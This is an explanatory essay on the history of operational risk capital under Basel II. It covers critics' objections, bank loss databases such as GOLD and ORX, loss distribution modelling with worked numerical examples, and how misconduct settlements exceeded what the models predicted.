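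This argument had weaknesses even in 2001. Goodhart conceded that the failure of a very large bank could disturb markets elsewhere, as Barings had disturbed the futures market in Osaka. The argument also fits rogue traders much better than legal risk, which the committee had kept in the definition. Many British life insurance and pension companies had recently faced claims over the same kind of unsuitable pension sale, an example Goodhart's paper quotes from an insurance broker's account of operational risk. Firms that copy one another's sales practices can all face the same lawsuits. The LIBOR penalties later showed that this could happen to large banks too.

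The academics' objection about measurement has held up better. They wrote that no adequate database existed and that even good data would be of little use for estimating rare, enormous losses. Some losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit, might not be known until years after the mistake. They considered a compulsory charge premature. The committee in effect responded by starting with crude formulas and using the charge to encourage banks to collect the missing data.

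Critics also worried that the charge would do harm. Goodhart warned that banks under pressure to earn the same return on more capital might take bigger risks or treat customers less fairly, which would produce more of the losses the charge was meant to cover. Daníelsson and colleagues called the charge a tax that could favour competitors outside banking. For example, a bank would need capital for a fund that tracks a share index, while an independent fund manager offering the same kind of fund would not.

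### Insurance and controls instead of capital

The European Union responded to that imbalance by considering whether to extend the charge to fund managers. Calomiris and Herring (2002), a paper by two American finance professors, opposed the extension and argued that capital was the wrong tool for banks as well. The trade association of American fund managers, whose members had an obvious interest in the conclusion, published the paper in *The Regulation of Operational Risk in Investment Management Companies*. But there was evidence for the complaint. In early 2001 Britain's Financial Services Authority tried the basic indicator on 950 investment firms. Required capital rose by more than 50 per cent on average, and by more than 250 per cent for investment managers, the least risky firms in the exercise.

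Calomiris and Herring's alternative was private insurance combined with direct supervision of procedures. One bank can't predict a large fraud, but the number of frauds across hundreds of banks should be fairly steady, so an insurer can pool the risk. The insurer would also charge careless banks more and have a reason to inspect them. Supervisors would check how each firm identifies and controls its risks. A capital charge tied to income, by contrast, gives a bank no reason to improve its controls. They added that if the committee only wanted more capital, it should raise the general requirement, a view consistent with Goodhart's.

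The Basel Committee accepted in principle that insurance should reduce the charge, but worried that an insurer might pay late, dispute the claim, cancel the policy or fail. A bank could then end up replacing operational risk with the risk that its insurer would not pay. The committee also worried that insured managers might become less careful. Power adds that supervisors thought the insurance market had too little capital to take on the risk, and that one very large claim might end the supply of cover. From September 2001 the committee was willing to consider recognizing insurance, but only for banks using the AMA. Calomiris and Herring asked why a policy that protected a large bank should not protect a small one.

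Goodhart disagreed with them about insurance, calling it "a bit far-fetched" as a solution for the time being. An insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how well a bank controls them, and the capital charge was arbitrary because this information was scarce. The broker Aon and the reinsurer Swiss Re had developed a new policy that covered fraud by outsiders but not by the bank's own staff, so it would not have covered Leeson's fraud. In the committee's survey, where banks reported any recovery from insurers, it averaged about 82 per cent of the loss. But banks reported no recovery for most losses, and the committee had worded the question so badly that nobody knew whether this meant that insurers had paid nothing or that the banks had no record of a payment.

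The case for supervising controls was stronger, and the committee partly agreed with it. In December 2001 it issued a draft of *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk*. Supervisors could also demand more capital from a badly run bank, but Calomiris and Herring objected that they could not reduce the charge for a well-run one. According to Power, the committee hesitated to score banks' controls because the scores might not be objective, and it expected good controls to lead to smaller losses later. Smaller losses would not lower the charge for a bank using either of the simple methods, because its losses did not enter the formula. Even under the AMA, loss data would not distinguish a bank that had prevented a fraud as large as the one that destroyed Barings from a bank that had merely been lucky.

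Goodhart would have targeted bankers' pay instead, but he thought most regulators were afraid to. A 1998 study of securities fraud, whose conclusions he endorsed, warned that fining dealers could lead firms to watch them less closely. It recommended penalties for managers at several levels, rewards for people who found weaknesses in controls, and a weaker link between managers' pay and the profits their dealers reported.

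## 1998 to 2009: banks and supervisors build loss databases

Under the AMA, a bank's capital charge depended partly on its own past losses, so banks using the method had to record them. Few banks had ever listed their duplicated payments, card frauds and lawsuits in one place. Basel II required at least five years of loss records, or three when a bank first adopted the AMA. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2006) describes how banks kept these records and how widely they differed in what they included.

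### What a loss record contains

Suppose a bank pays a customer's supplier twice by mistake. The bank's record of the loss might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of occurrence | 3 March |
| Date of discovery | 12 March |
| Accounting date | 31 March, when the bank books the loss |
| Business line | Payment and settlement |
| Event type | Execution, delivery and process management |
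| Gross loss | €80,000 |
| Recovery | €50,000, which the supplier returns in June |
| Cause | The payment software did not flag duplicates |

Banks also measured the size of a loss differently, because Basel II did not define "gross loss". After a fire, some recorded the building's accounting value, some its market value and some the cost of replacing it, in roughly equal numbers. Many also subtracted any money they recovered within a few days. If the supplier had returned the full €80,000 that quickly, these banks would typically have recorded no loss.

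Supervisors did least with the cause. The committee's description of the form it sent to banks in 2008 lists dates, business line, event type, loss and recoveries, but no cause. The committee's 2001 grid has no place for causes either. It has eight business lines (corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, agency services, asset management and retail brokerage) and seven event types, which makes 56 cells. The trade magazine Risk (2004) published the shares of each event type among the losses that 89 banks reported for 2001:

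| Event type | Example | Share of losses by number | Share by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader hides losses | 3% | 7% |
| External fraud | A thief uses a stolen card | 42% | 16% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | A dismissed employee wins a claim | 9% | 7% |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank sells unsuitable investments | 7% | 13% |
| Damage to physical assets | A flood wrecks a branch | 1% | 24% |
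| Business disruption and system failures | The computers fail for a day | 1% | 3% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A payment goes out twice | 35% | 29% |

Banks had to be able to sort their losses into this grid for supervisors, but could use another one internally. Some sorted by type of customer instead of type of product, and some by cause. When a failure hit several business lines, some banks assigned the whole loss to the line that suffered most, while others divided it. If a bank splits a €9 million computer failure equally among three lines, its records contain three losses of €3 million, and anyone using them to estimate how large a single failure can be will underestimate it.

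### A loan obtained with forged documents

Suppose a company borrows €500,000 using forged accounts. The bank's rules require the loan officer to call the auditor whose signature appears on them, but the officer doesn't call. A year later the company stops repaying the loan. The bank sells the collateral for €200,000 and loses €300,000.

The case fits the definition of operational risk in two ways, since the forgery is an external event and the missing telephone call is a failed process. The first entries in the loss record are easy to complete. The business line is commercial banking, and the event type is external fraud, although it would be internal fraud if the company had bribed the officer. The gross loss is €500,000 and the recovery is €200,000.

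But the loss is also an unpaid loan, and the bank's credit department has already recorded it as one. The Basel Committee's *QIS 2* (2001) told banks to report such losses as operational even if that meant counting them twice, because the committee wanted a "clean" database. Its capital rules left such losses under credit risk, however, so the €300,000 would not affect the operational risk charge.

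The committee also wanted banks to separate these losses from other credit losses in their internal measurements. Thirlwell (2003), who had until recently been in charge of operational risk at the British Bankers' Association, called this costly and unnecessary in *Response to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation Paper (CP3)*. He thought senior managers would struggle to see the point, but he would have accepted a simple flag on the record.

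In trading, by contrast, a loss is operational if a trader breaks the bank's limits and loses money when prices fall. A lender who skips a fraud check and a trader who ignores a limit have both failed to follow procedure, but only the trader's loss counts towards the operational charge, largely because credit departments had been recording loan frauds for years. Banks also disagreed about credit card fraud. About half treated all of it as operational, while the other half did so only when a third party had committed it.

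Banks could lower their capital requirements by choosing how to classify losses. Some used a method for credit risk in which supervisors fixed the share of a loan that a bank would lose on default, so a larger loss did not raise the capital required. A bank that combined this method with the AMA could lower its charge by recording a large operational loss as a credit loss. Banks that estimated their own credit losses and used the standardized approach for operational risk had an incentive to record credit losses as operational, because their operational charge depended only on income. The Basel Committee warned about both practices in 2006. A bank could also call a loss "strategic" and leave it out of the calculation. Many banks treated bad business decisions by senior managers this way, while many others classed them as operational. These differences don't prove that banks were cheating,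 because two honest banks could classify the same losses differently and report different totals.

### Pooling losses without naming the bank

Even a careful bank had few large losses to record, and Basel II required AMA banks to use external data as well. In 2000 the British Bankers' Association set up a shared database, now known as GOLD, with 22 banks. Finextra's *BBA launches operational risk database* describes how banks sent in their losses and the association removed anything that identified the source before returning the collection to the participants. By 2003 the database had about 30 members.

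Anonymity made the data less useful. To judge whether another bank's fraud could happen to it, a bank needs to know the other bank's size, its lines of business and how good its controls were, but those details might identify the other bank. Some banks stayed out of the pools anyway because they worried about confidentiality. GOLD partly compensates by recording what happened, why, and which controls failed. It also offers smaller pools of similar firms, according to UK Finance (2022), the association's successor. UK Finance has handed the running of the database to a company called RiskBusiness.

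The other main pool is run by ORX, a non-profit association that banks founded in 2002. Under ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011), members may define and record losses however they like internally, but must follow the common standards when they submit them. According to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, ORX's first public report covered five years, 36 institutions and 63,554 events with losses of €21.8 billion. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data 2026* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in losses.

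ORX members now submit data four times a year. ORX checks the data, then lets members compare themselves with other banks or download individual events, according to its *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. Only members can use the service, but anyone can read the standards. Each event has a business line, an event type, a product and a process, and the largest events have extra details. The event types still come from the Basel grid. ORX told the European Banking Authority (EBA) that this list was more than twenty years old and needed updating, and that its members wanted regulators everywhere to adopt the same replacement. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025) sets out a new European classification for banks above a certain size, which must keep ten years of loss data.

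Banks that did not want to share their losses could buy databases that commercial firms had compiled from press reports, or collect the reports themselves. RiskBusiness has a library of more than 50,000 publicly known losses, which GOLD members can also use. Press databases can name the bank, but they include only losses that journalists hear about. Databases of AI incidents built from the news have the same limit. Newspapers don't report a €30,000 payment error or a large fraud that a bank settles quietly. This fits the Basel Committee's finding that the pools of shared losses seemed to cover a wider range of events.

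Power saw a paradox in supervisors letting banks use internal measures of risk when the banks had too little loss data of their own. They had to use data on other banks' losses, which made the measures partly external. The shortage was worst for the largest losses, which mattered most for capital and which most banks had never had.

Losses borrowed from other banks also needed adjusting for size. If a bank ten times larger loses €10 million to a fraud, it isn't obvious whether a small bank should prepare for €1 million or the full €10 million. Barings lost more than twice its capital through one trader, so scaling losses in proportion to size can be badly wrong. Thirlwell, GOLD's first chairman, thought no such adjustment could work, because banks differ in culture and risk tolerance. He had repeatedly given the committee "health warnings" about pooled data. GOLD's members used the data to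 think through what might go wrong, which he considered the proper use, but by 2006 some banks were feeding outside losses straight into their models.

### What the banks reported in 2002 and 2008

Supervisors also collected loss data. After a trial with 30 banks covering 1998 to 2000, the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Data Collection Exercise* (2002) asked for every operational loss in 2001 and promised complete confidentiality. Eighty-nine banks from 19 countries reported 47,269 losses. The amounts in Banque Magazine's *Risques opérationnels* (2003) for the eight business lines total about €7.7 billion.

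The banks reported an average of 531 losses each, or fewer than ten per cell of the grid. Since 61 per cent of the losses were in retail banking, many of the other cells must have been nearly empty. Only 2 per cent of the losses exceeded €1 million. Only 36 per cent of the banks said their data were fully reliable.

One year's losses were also a poor guide to later years. In 2001, damage to physical assets made up 1 per cent of the events but 24 per cent of the value, because of the 11 September attacks and serious floods. In the next international exercise, its share of yearly losses was below 2 per cent.

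That exercise was much bigger. For the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), 121 banks from 17 countries took part and 119 supplied losses, usually for at least three years. They reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion, and a few of these accounted for most of the money:

| Losses reported in 2008 | Number | Value | Share of value |
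|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 10,595,318 | €59.6 billion | 100% |
| Losses of €20,000 or more | 171,882 | €53.7 billion | 90% |
| The 20 largest losses | 20 | €17.6 billion | 29.5% |

The 1.6 per cent of losses that reached €20,000 made up 90 per cent of the total value. The other 10.4 million losses averaged less than €600 each, while the twenty largest averaged €880 million. Banks could therefore learn a lot about small losses from their own records and still know almost nothing about the size of the next very large one. Several of the largest losses came from accounting fraud at corporate clients of North American banks and were recorded mainly in 2002. Most banks supplied data only up to the end of 2007 or March 2008, so the data exclude the worst of the financial crisis.

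The committee kept individual banks anonymous by publishing mostly medians, and it omitted the median when fewer than four banks had supplied data. The figures support its conclusion that banks had made considerable progress since 2002. Twenty-six banks had between five and seven years of consistent records, and another seven had longer ones.

But better recording changed the mix of reported losses. External fraud fell from 44 per cent of losses in the 2002 exercise to 26 per cent in 2008. The committee suggested that banks had been tracking fraud by outsiders long before they began tracking their own mistakes, so the early figures exaggerated its share. Banks preparing to use the AMA also reported more large losses than other banks, even after allowing for size. They may have been riskier, since they tended to be more complex, or they may have been better at finding losses. A supervisor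 looking only at the totals could therefore mistake thorough reporting for higher risk.

### Losses that stayed out of the records

To save work, banks set a threshold and ignored smaller losses. Basel II suggested €10,000 as an example. In 2008 all 18 Japanese banks used thresholds below €1,000, most of the North American banks that gave a figure used one between €5,000 and €10,000, and three European banks used €20,000 or more. At a threshold of €10,000, a faulty payment system that makes 200 separate errors of €8,000 costs the bank €1.6 million and may not appear in its loss records. *Operational Risk - Key Problems with the Advanced Measurement Approach* gives another reason the missing entries matter, using a comparison with air crashes. A disaster often results from several minor faults that happen to coincide, and a threshold removes the minor faults from the data.

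Legal losses were large but reached the records late. Banks tended to date a loss from when they booked it or settled the case. They feared that disclosing an expected settlement would help the other side win and lead it to ask for more. A bank that sold unsuitable investments in 2003 and settled in 2009 might show no loss from them in between. When the loss did appear, it would raise the capital charge of a department that might have fixed the problem long before. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) found that banks still differed widely over when such losses entered their capital calculations.

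Near misses were even harder to record, because staff usually started a record when they noticed a loss. If a bank sends €50 million to the wrong account and gets it back that afternoon, its controls have failed as badly as if the money had vanished, but its books show no loss. Some banks collected near misses anyway, often only those above a minimum size. They used the records to spot trends or imagine possible disasters, but generally not to calculate capital.

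Staff also had reasons not to report losses. The article on the AMA's problems describes a traditional bank culture that encouraged employees to hide errors and poor decisions. Basel II may have made this worse by requiring AMA banks to divide their operational risk capital among the main business lines and create incentives for better management. That gave department heads a financial reason to report less, even though supervisors depended on them for honest records.

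Banks checked their loss records against the general ledger, the main set of accounts. Banque Magazine warned that in a large bank this could be a major project in itself, but that without it nobody could be confident that staff had reported everything. The comparison can reveal losses that a department booked but failed to report, but near misses come to light only if someone who saw the mistake is willing to mention it.

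## 2004 to 2014: banks model the one-in-a-thousand-year loss

Banks still had to turn their own loss records and the pooled loss data into a capital figure. Basel II required AMA banks to estimate the 99.9th percentile of their total losses in a year but let them choose the method. Most used the loss distribution approach, in which a bank estimates separately how many losses it will have and how large each will be. Shevchenko and Peters (2013), in *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*, put operational risk capital at a major Australian bank in 2012 at A$1.8 to 2.5 billion, or 8 to 10 per cent of its total capital.

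### From loss records to a capital figure

The bank first divides its losses into cells, often following the Basel grid, and models each cell separately. Suppose one cell covers fraud by outsiders in commercial banking, with an average of 25 losses a year. The number varies from year to year, so the bank fits a frequency distribution, which gives the probability of 20 losses, or 30, or none. In the Basel Committee's 2008 survey of 42 AMA banks, 93 per cent used the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. With an average of 25, most years have between 20 and 30 losses.

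The bank then fits a severity distribution, a curve for the size of a single loss. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Its parameters are μ, the average of the logarithms, and σ, a measure of their spread. If μ is 10 and σ is 2, half of all losses are below about €22,000, one in twenty is above €590,000, and one in a thousand is above €10 million.

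With both curves, the bank can simulate a year on a computer. The program draws a number of losses from the first curve, say 27, then draws 27 sizes from the second and adds them up. After a million simulated years, the bank ranks the totals and takes the thousandth largest, which is the 99.9th percentile. It may subtract the expected loss if it can show that it covers that loss elsewhere. Finally, it repeats the process for every cell and combines the results.

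### One loss in 25,000

Böcker and Klüppelberg's *Operational VaR* (2005) gives an approximation that makes it easier to see what determines the one-in-a-thousand-year loss. When a few losses are far larger than the rest, an extreme yearly total nearly always comes from one enormous loss rather than many moderate ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds some large amount is therefore roughly the chance that a single loss exceeds it, multiplied by the number of losses in a year.

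For the cell with 25 losses, the bank wants an amount that the year's total exceeds with probability 0.001. Under the short cut, the chance that any one loss exceeds this amount must be 0.001 ÷ 25, or 0.00004, which is one loss in 25,000. On a bell curve, this point lies 3.944 standard deviations above the average. The logarithm of the loss is therefore 10 + 2 × 3.944, or 17.89, and the loss is about €59 million. The short cut leaves out the ordinary losses of the year. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (Opdyke, 2014) sets out a later correction that would add their average yearly total, about €4 million.

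If σ is 2.2 instead of 2, the same calculation gives €129 million:

| σ | Median loss | Average total per year | A loss above €10 million happens about every | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | €22,000 | €2.8 million | 118 years | €27 million |
| 2.0 | €22,000 | €4.1 million | 36 years | €59 million |
| 2.2 | €22,000 | €6.2 million | 15 years | €129 million |

A 10 per cent increase in σ more than doubles the capital because the formula multiplies σ by nearly four in the exponent. Raising σ by 0.2 adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the loss, which multiplies the loss by e to the power 0.79, or 2.2. The median loss doesn't change, so the bank's everyday records look much the same in all three rows. Having 10 per cent more losses each year would instead raise the bank's capital by only about 5 per cent.

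Errors of this size are easy to make. Five years of records give the bank 125 losses in this cell. Even if the lognormal is exactly the right curve, an estimate of σ from 125 losses will be wrong by 0.2 or more about one time in nine. Ames and colleagues found a worse case in the disguised records of an American bank, where many combinations of μ and σ fitted one cell almost equally well but implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion.

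Errors in the two directions do not cancel out either. The average of €27 million and €129 million is €78 million, well above the correct €59 million. Opdyke, who ran operational risk modelling at the finance company GE Capital, tested this by drawing 1,000 sets of losses from a known curve, for which the correct capital was $391 million. The capital estimates from these sets averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of $834 million. So the usual method overstated capital on average, although it could easily understate it for a particular bank. Opdyke devised a correction that removes most of the bias. GE Capital had recently come under the American rules and so had an interest in lower figures, but anyone can repeat the simulation.

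### How much data the percentile needs

With enough records, a bank could read the percentile straight from them without fitting a curve. Shevchenko and Peters considered a bank with ten losses a year from a lognormal distribution with σ of 2. They calculated that it would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records, to get within 10 per cent of the right answer. The whole ORX pool held about 1.3 million losses in 2026. Estimating the size that one loss in a thousand exceeds is much easier, but a bank with 1,000 losses would still have a margin of error larger than the figure itself.

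Banks therefore had to fit a curve to the losses they had and extend it far beyond the largest one. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether internal or external data could support an estimate at the 99.9th percentile. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the rules instead. Giulio Mignola ran operational risk at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and chaired ORX. He argued at a London conference that the standard was fundamentally flawed because one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the data, as Central Banking reported in *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*.

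Supervisors also had no practical way to check whether a model was wrong. A market risk model makes a prediction every trading day, so it can be compared with actual results about 250 times a year, while an operational risk model makes only one prediction a year. Suppose the true σ in the example is 2.2, but the bank estimates 2 and holds €59 million. Its losses will exceed that amount about once in 240 years instead of once in 1,000, but both are too rare for anyone to notice the difference within a career. The Basel Committee told banks to measure "in some fashion" how their models had performed against actual losses, but did not explain how that could test a thousand-year estimate.

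### Four kinds of evidence

Because data was scarce, Basel II required banks to use four inputs: their own losses, other banks' losses, scenario analysis, and "business environment and internal control factors", meaning evidence about how risky the business is and how good its controls are. Each bank could decide how much weight to give each input.

In the 2008 survey, only 29 per cent of banks put other banks' losses directly into the capital calculation, while 86 per cent used them in scenario analysis.

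In scenario analysis, managers and risk specialists met to imagine severe losses the bank had not yet had, and estimated how often they might occur and how much they might cost. Shevchenko and Peters note that many participants knew little statistics, so the questions had to be simple. Studies suggested that experts could readily answer questions of the form "how often would we lose €10 million or more?" The modellers then looked for a severity curve that matched the answers.

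Managers' answers could matter as much as the data. In the table above, an estimate that a €10 million fraud would happen about every 36 years supports a σ of 2 and capital of €59 million, while an estimate of every 15 years supports a σ of 2.2 and capital of €129 million. Someone who has worked at the bank for 20 years has no good way of choosing between these estimates. Managers may also prefer the answer that leads to a lower capital requirement for their department, and in 2009 the Basel Committee found that banks lacked consistent controls against bias in scenarios.

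Control factors were the hardest of the four to use. They can include whether staff reconcile accounts on time, who has access to which systems, whether the bank records sales conversations, and how it screens new employees. Ames and colleagues point out that nobody had a standard for what counts as a good control environment. It was also hard to estimate how many frauds better screening would prevent. Only ten of the 42 banks reported that control factors directly determined part of their capital. Many more used them indirectly, and about a quarter adjusted the capital figure afterwards, for instance by raising the share assigned to a department with weak controls.

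That was a serious gap, because control factors and scenarios were the only inputs that could reflect an improvement before years of smaller losses had built up.

### Which curve to extend

The choice of curve largely decided the result, because two curves can fit the same 125 losses almost equally well and differ enormously at the one loss in 25,000 that determines capital. In the 2008 survey, 31 per cent of banks fitted one curve to all their losses, and 29 per cent fitted one to the ordinary losses and another to the largest. The lognormal was the most popular single curve. For the largest losses alone, banks mostly used the generalized Pareto distribution, which comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods. A bank's required capital could also change even if its business had not. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational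 Risk* (2021) warns that capital can jump from one year to the next because new data lead the bank to select a different type of curve.

Pareto curves have a parameter called the tail index, usually written α. The chance that a loss exceeds a large amount is inversely proportional to that amount raised to the power α, so a smaller α means more very large losses. When α is 1, doubling the amount halves the chance of exceeding it. Losses between €1 million and €2 million then contribute as much to the average as those between €2 million and €4 million, or between €4 million and €8 million, and so on without end. The average loss is therefore infinite, as it is for any α below 1.

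*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) recounts that Moscadelli fitted such curves to the Basel Committee's loss data in a 2004 Bank of Italy paper. The estimated α was below 1 in six of the eight business lines, though by the usual statistical test it was clearly below 1 in only two. Böcker and Klüppelberg calculated how this could affect capital. If the most likely size of a year's largest loss is €1 million, the 99.9th percentile of that loss is about €524 million at an α of 1.2, €2 billion at 1.0 and €15.5 billion at 0.8. The data were barely enough to distinguish these values of α.

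Opdyke records that many modellers rejected infinite-mean curves because no bank can lose an infinite amount, while others replied that the rules required a percentile, which exists even when the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang side mostly with the second group. They accept that real losses have a limit, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the available data better, and that capping the curve can make the results depend on where the modeller sets the cap.

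Pooled data also make Moscadelli's result less conclusive. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) reports evidence that individual banks' losses have a finite average, even if their variance is infinite. Mixing the losses of very large and much smaller banks may exaggerate the tail. But a bank that needed the pool because it had no large losses of its own could not easily check whether its average loss was finite.

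### Adding up the cells

Basel II required banks to add the capital for their cells together unless they could convince their supervisor that a smaller total was justified. Adding them assumes that every cell has its one-in-a-thousand-year loss in the same year. For ten cells like the one in the example, this gives about €590 million. If losses in the ten cells are independent, the total is about €210 million, even after allowing for ordinary losses. Assumptions about correlation were therefore banks' biggest opportunity to reduce their capital, and they had very little evidence about it.

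The most common way to estimate how losses in different cells were related was expert judgement, which 40 per cent of the banks in the 2008 survey used. Another 29 per cent did not model the relationship at all. Many of the rest used a Gaussian copula, a formula that links the cells but treats simultaneous extreme losses as very unlikely. The Basel Committee warned that this might underestimate the chance of several disasters at once. Large losses could coincide because a recession can bring more fraud and more lawsuits, and a new senior manager can weaken controls in several departments. In their annual stress tests, American supervisors asked banks to model operational losses as depending on factors such as unemployment, although the banks' capital models normally assumed that each loss was independent of the others.

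Banks also varied in how many cells they used, from a single cell at one bank to more than 1,000 at four others. A bank with few cells usually got a lower figure, because the standard model assumes that losses within a cell are independent. The committee complained that banks often justified their choice only by the data they had.

Adding the cells' capital figures together could understate the total a bank needed, although the rule looked cautious. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) drew attention to how extremely heavy tails affect the benefits of diversification. Under the short cut for Pareto losses, two identical, independent cells with an α of 1.2 need about 1.8 times the capital of one cell, which is less than the sum of their separate figures. With an α of 0.8, they need about 2.4 times as much as one cell, which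 is more than the sum.

### Different banks, different evidence

In 2006 the Basel Committee described banks' practice as very diverse and said that many did not yet have a fully worked-out model. It had left them this freedom deliberately, so that methods could develop. By 2009 the banks had made progress but still differed in nearly every choice that affected capital. The committee acknowledged that two banks with similar risks could hold different amounts simply because they used different models. The sources of their estimates varied by region:

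| Median share of capital from each input | Own losses | Other banks' losses | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16% | 27% | 50% |
| Europe | 36% | 38% | 64% |
| Japan | 15% | Not used directly | 84% |
| North America | 50% | 37% | 33% |

Each median covers only the banks that used that input directly, so the rows don't add up to 100 per cent. The survey does not show how much capital each method produced for the same bank, so it is better evidence that methods differed than that results did. But Japanese banks' figures came mostly from managers' estimates of possible losses, while American banks relied mostly on past losses, and both kinds of figure went into the capital ratio as a 99.9th percentile.

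Supervisors' views explain part of the contrast. According to Ames and colleagues, American supervisors distrusted scenarios and control factors because a bank could adjust them to reduce its capital, and preferred models tied to recorded losses. Bankers believed these inputs could only raise their capital. European supervisors accepted more judgement. Several large European banks obtained a capital reduction for insurance, which no American bank was known to have done by 2014. Shevchenko and Peters add that some regulators limited how far a modelled charge could fall below the standardized one, for example to 25 per cent. The committee itself expected scenarios and other banks' losses to raise the figure calculated from a bank's own losses alone.

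Relying on recorded losses protected American supervisors against optimistic managers, but it also meant that a large penalty at one bank entered the shared databases without the bank's name and raised the capital of others. Banks that had never helped to set LIBOR could have to hold more capital because of the LIBOR fines, and could not prove that the losses were irrelevant to them. Ames and colleagues called this a one-way system, in which capital rose after each disaster even if every bank had since fixed the weakness. Two of the three worked for the consulting firm Oliver Wyman and the third had support from State Street, a bank, so they were not neutral, but their criticism follows directly from how the models work.

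### Idealists, pragmatists and the modellers' defence

Power described the underlying disagreement in 2003, before banks were using most of these models. Those he calls calculative idealists want a number that represents the true cost of a risk. They want good data on how often losses happen, and regard market risk models as the standard to aim for. Calculative pragmatists use numbers to direct managers' attention and don't expect them to describe reality. ANZ, an Australian bank, used a scorecard to divide capital among its departments, and Bankers Trust scored each activity on its inherent risk, its controls and its past losses. Power presents idealism and pragmatism as extremes that rarely exist in pure form.

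The AMA under Basel II reflected both attitudes. The 99.9th percentile suited idealists, while the workshops, the review of controls and the rule that banks use the results in daily management suited pragmatists. American supervisors leaned towards the idealists by trusting recorded losses over judgement, but no bank had enough recorded losses to make the number as accurate as idealists wanted.

The number also often failed the pragmatists' test. It could direct attention usefully without being accurate, but it needed to fall when a department became safer. If a department improves its controls and its capital charge then rises because another bank was fined, the charge misleads its manager. Scenario workshops were more useful, because Ames and colleagues found that people who talked through a possible loss often thought of new ways to prevent it. A bank could benefit from those ideas without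 calculating any percentile.

The modellers nevertheless had a strong defence. Böcker and Klüppelberg point out that actuaries have combined the number and size of insurance claims since Filip Lundberg's work in 1903, so the basic method was old and respectable. Supervisors had asked for the one-in-a-thousand-year estimate. Ames and colleagues suggested that banks estimate a much lower percentile, such as the 95th, and that regulators multiply the result, as they did for market risk. The multiplier would still be a judgement, but regulators would make it openly and apply the same one to every bank.

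The modellers could also argue that their unstable figures reflected the uncertainty better than a stable formula did. The charges based on income were stable only because they ignored how well a bank was run. A bank whose model gives anything from $500 million to $5 billion has learned how little it knows about its largest possible loss, and can see which assumption affects the result most. It has also learned that many small payment errors threaten its survival much less than one fraud on the scale of Leeson's.

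This is a good argument for banks using the models to think about their own risks, but a weaker argument for using them to set a legal minimum. If a bank's data fit loss estimates of $500 million and $5 billion almost equally well, the bank has a reason to choose $500 million, and its supervisor has no evidence that could prove the choice wrong.

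## 2008 to 2026: losses outrun the models and regulators withdraw them

In January 2008 Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had taken enormous unauthorized positions. Kerviel had evaded numerous layers of computer controls and audits, and the trades cost the bank more than $7 billion, according to Curti and Migueis in *The information value of past losses in operational risk*. Leeson had lost Barings about $1.3 billion. Operational risk managers had been citing Barings for over a decade, so they already had a name for Kerviel's loss and a way to classify it in the grid.

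### Settlements from ordinary business

Much larger losses came from business that senior managers knew about. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, American banks granted mortgages improperly, packaged them into securities for investors and later foreclosed improperly on borrowers who stopped paying. The bills arrived years afterwards, as settlements with borrowers, investors and governments. Curti and Migueis added up the operational losses of at least $20,000 that 38 large banks in the United States had recorded from 2000 to 2017. The total exceeded $230 billion:

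| Event type | Losses, 2000 to 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | $180 billion | 78% |
| Execution, delivery and process management | $31 billion | 13% |
| The other five types together | About $20 billion | Under 10% |

The last row combines five types of loss, including those from rogue traders, stolen cards, floods and computer breakdowns. Rogue trading had been the standard example of operational risk since Barings, yet these banks lost about nine times as much through their treatment of customers and markets as through all five types together. Losses of that kind, classed as "clients, products and business practices", had made up only 13 per cent of the total value in the Basel Committee's figures for 2001, which came from a different group of banks.

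Losses in most quarters were too small to give much warning of this. A bank lost less than $12 million in half of all quarters and less than $62 million in 75 per cent of them. The average quarterly loss was $183 million because a few quarters had catastrophic losses.

No public record compares each bank's modelled capital with what it later paid, so it is hard to say how far the models fell short. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) says only that capital requirements had not been enough to cover some banks' losses. But the data the models used give an idea of the gap. The twenty largest losses that 119 banks reported to the committee in 2008 averaged €880 million. The five mortgage servicers that settled with American states a few years later agreed to a total of $25 billion, an average of $5 billion each.

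The standard AMA model also suited these losses badly because it treats each loss as an independent draw from a probability distribution. A mortgage lender with a bad procedure repeats the same mistake thousands of times and may then pay for all of them in one negotiated sum. The size of that sum depends partly on how severe prosecutors and regulators are, and they became much more severe after the crisis. A bank could not have predicted that change from its records of routine losses such as duplicated payments. The committee acknowledged that fines for misconduct are hard to predict with internal models.

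### Why capital rose after the conduct had ended

Suppose a bank sells unsuitable mortgages until 2007 and settles for €1 billion in 2013. Banks usually recorded legal losses this late, so the bank's model may have had no data on the loss while the sales were still going on.

The settlement then enters the data all at once. In the earlier example, the bank needs €59 million of capital for a cell with 125 losses in five years and a σ of 2. Adding one loss of €1 billion and refitting the lognormal curve raises σ to about 2.2 and the 99.9th percentile to about €145 million. The cell's capital more than doubles six years after the bank stopped selling the mortgages, but it would still have covered only about a seventh of the settlement.

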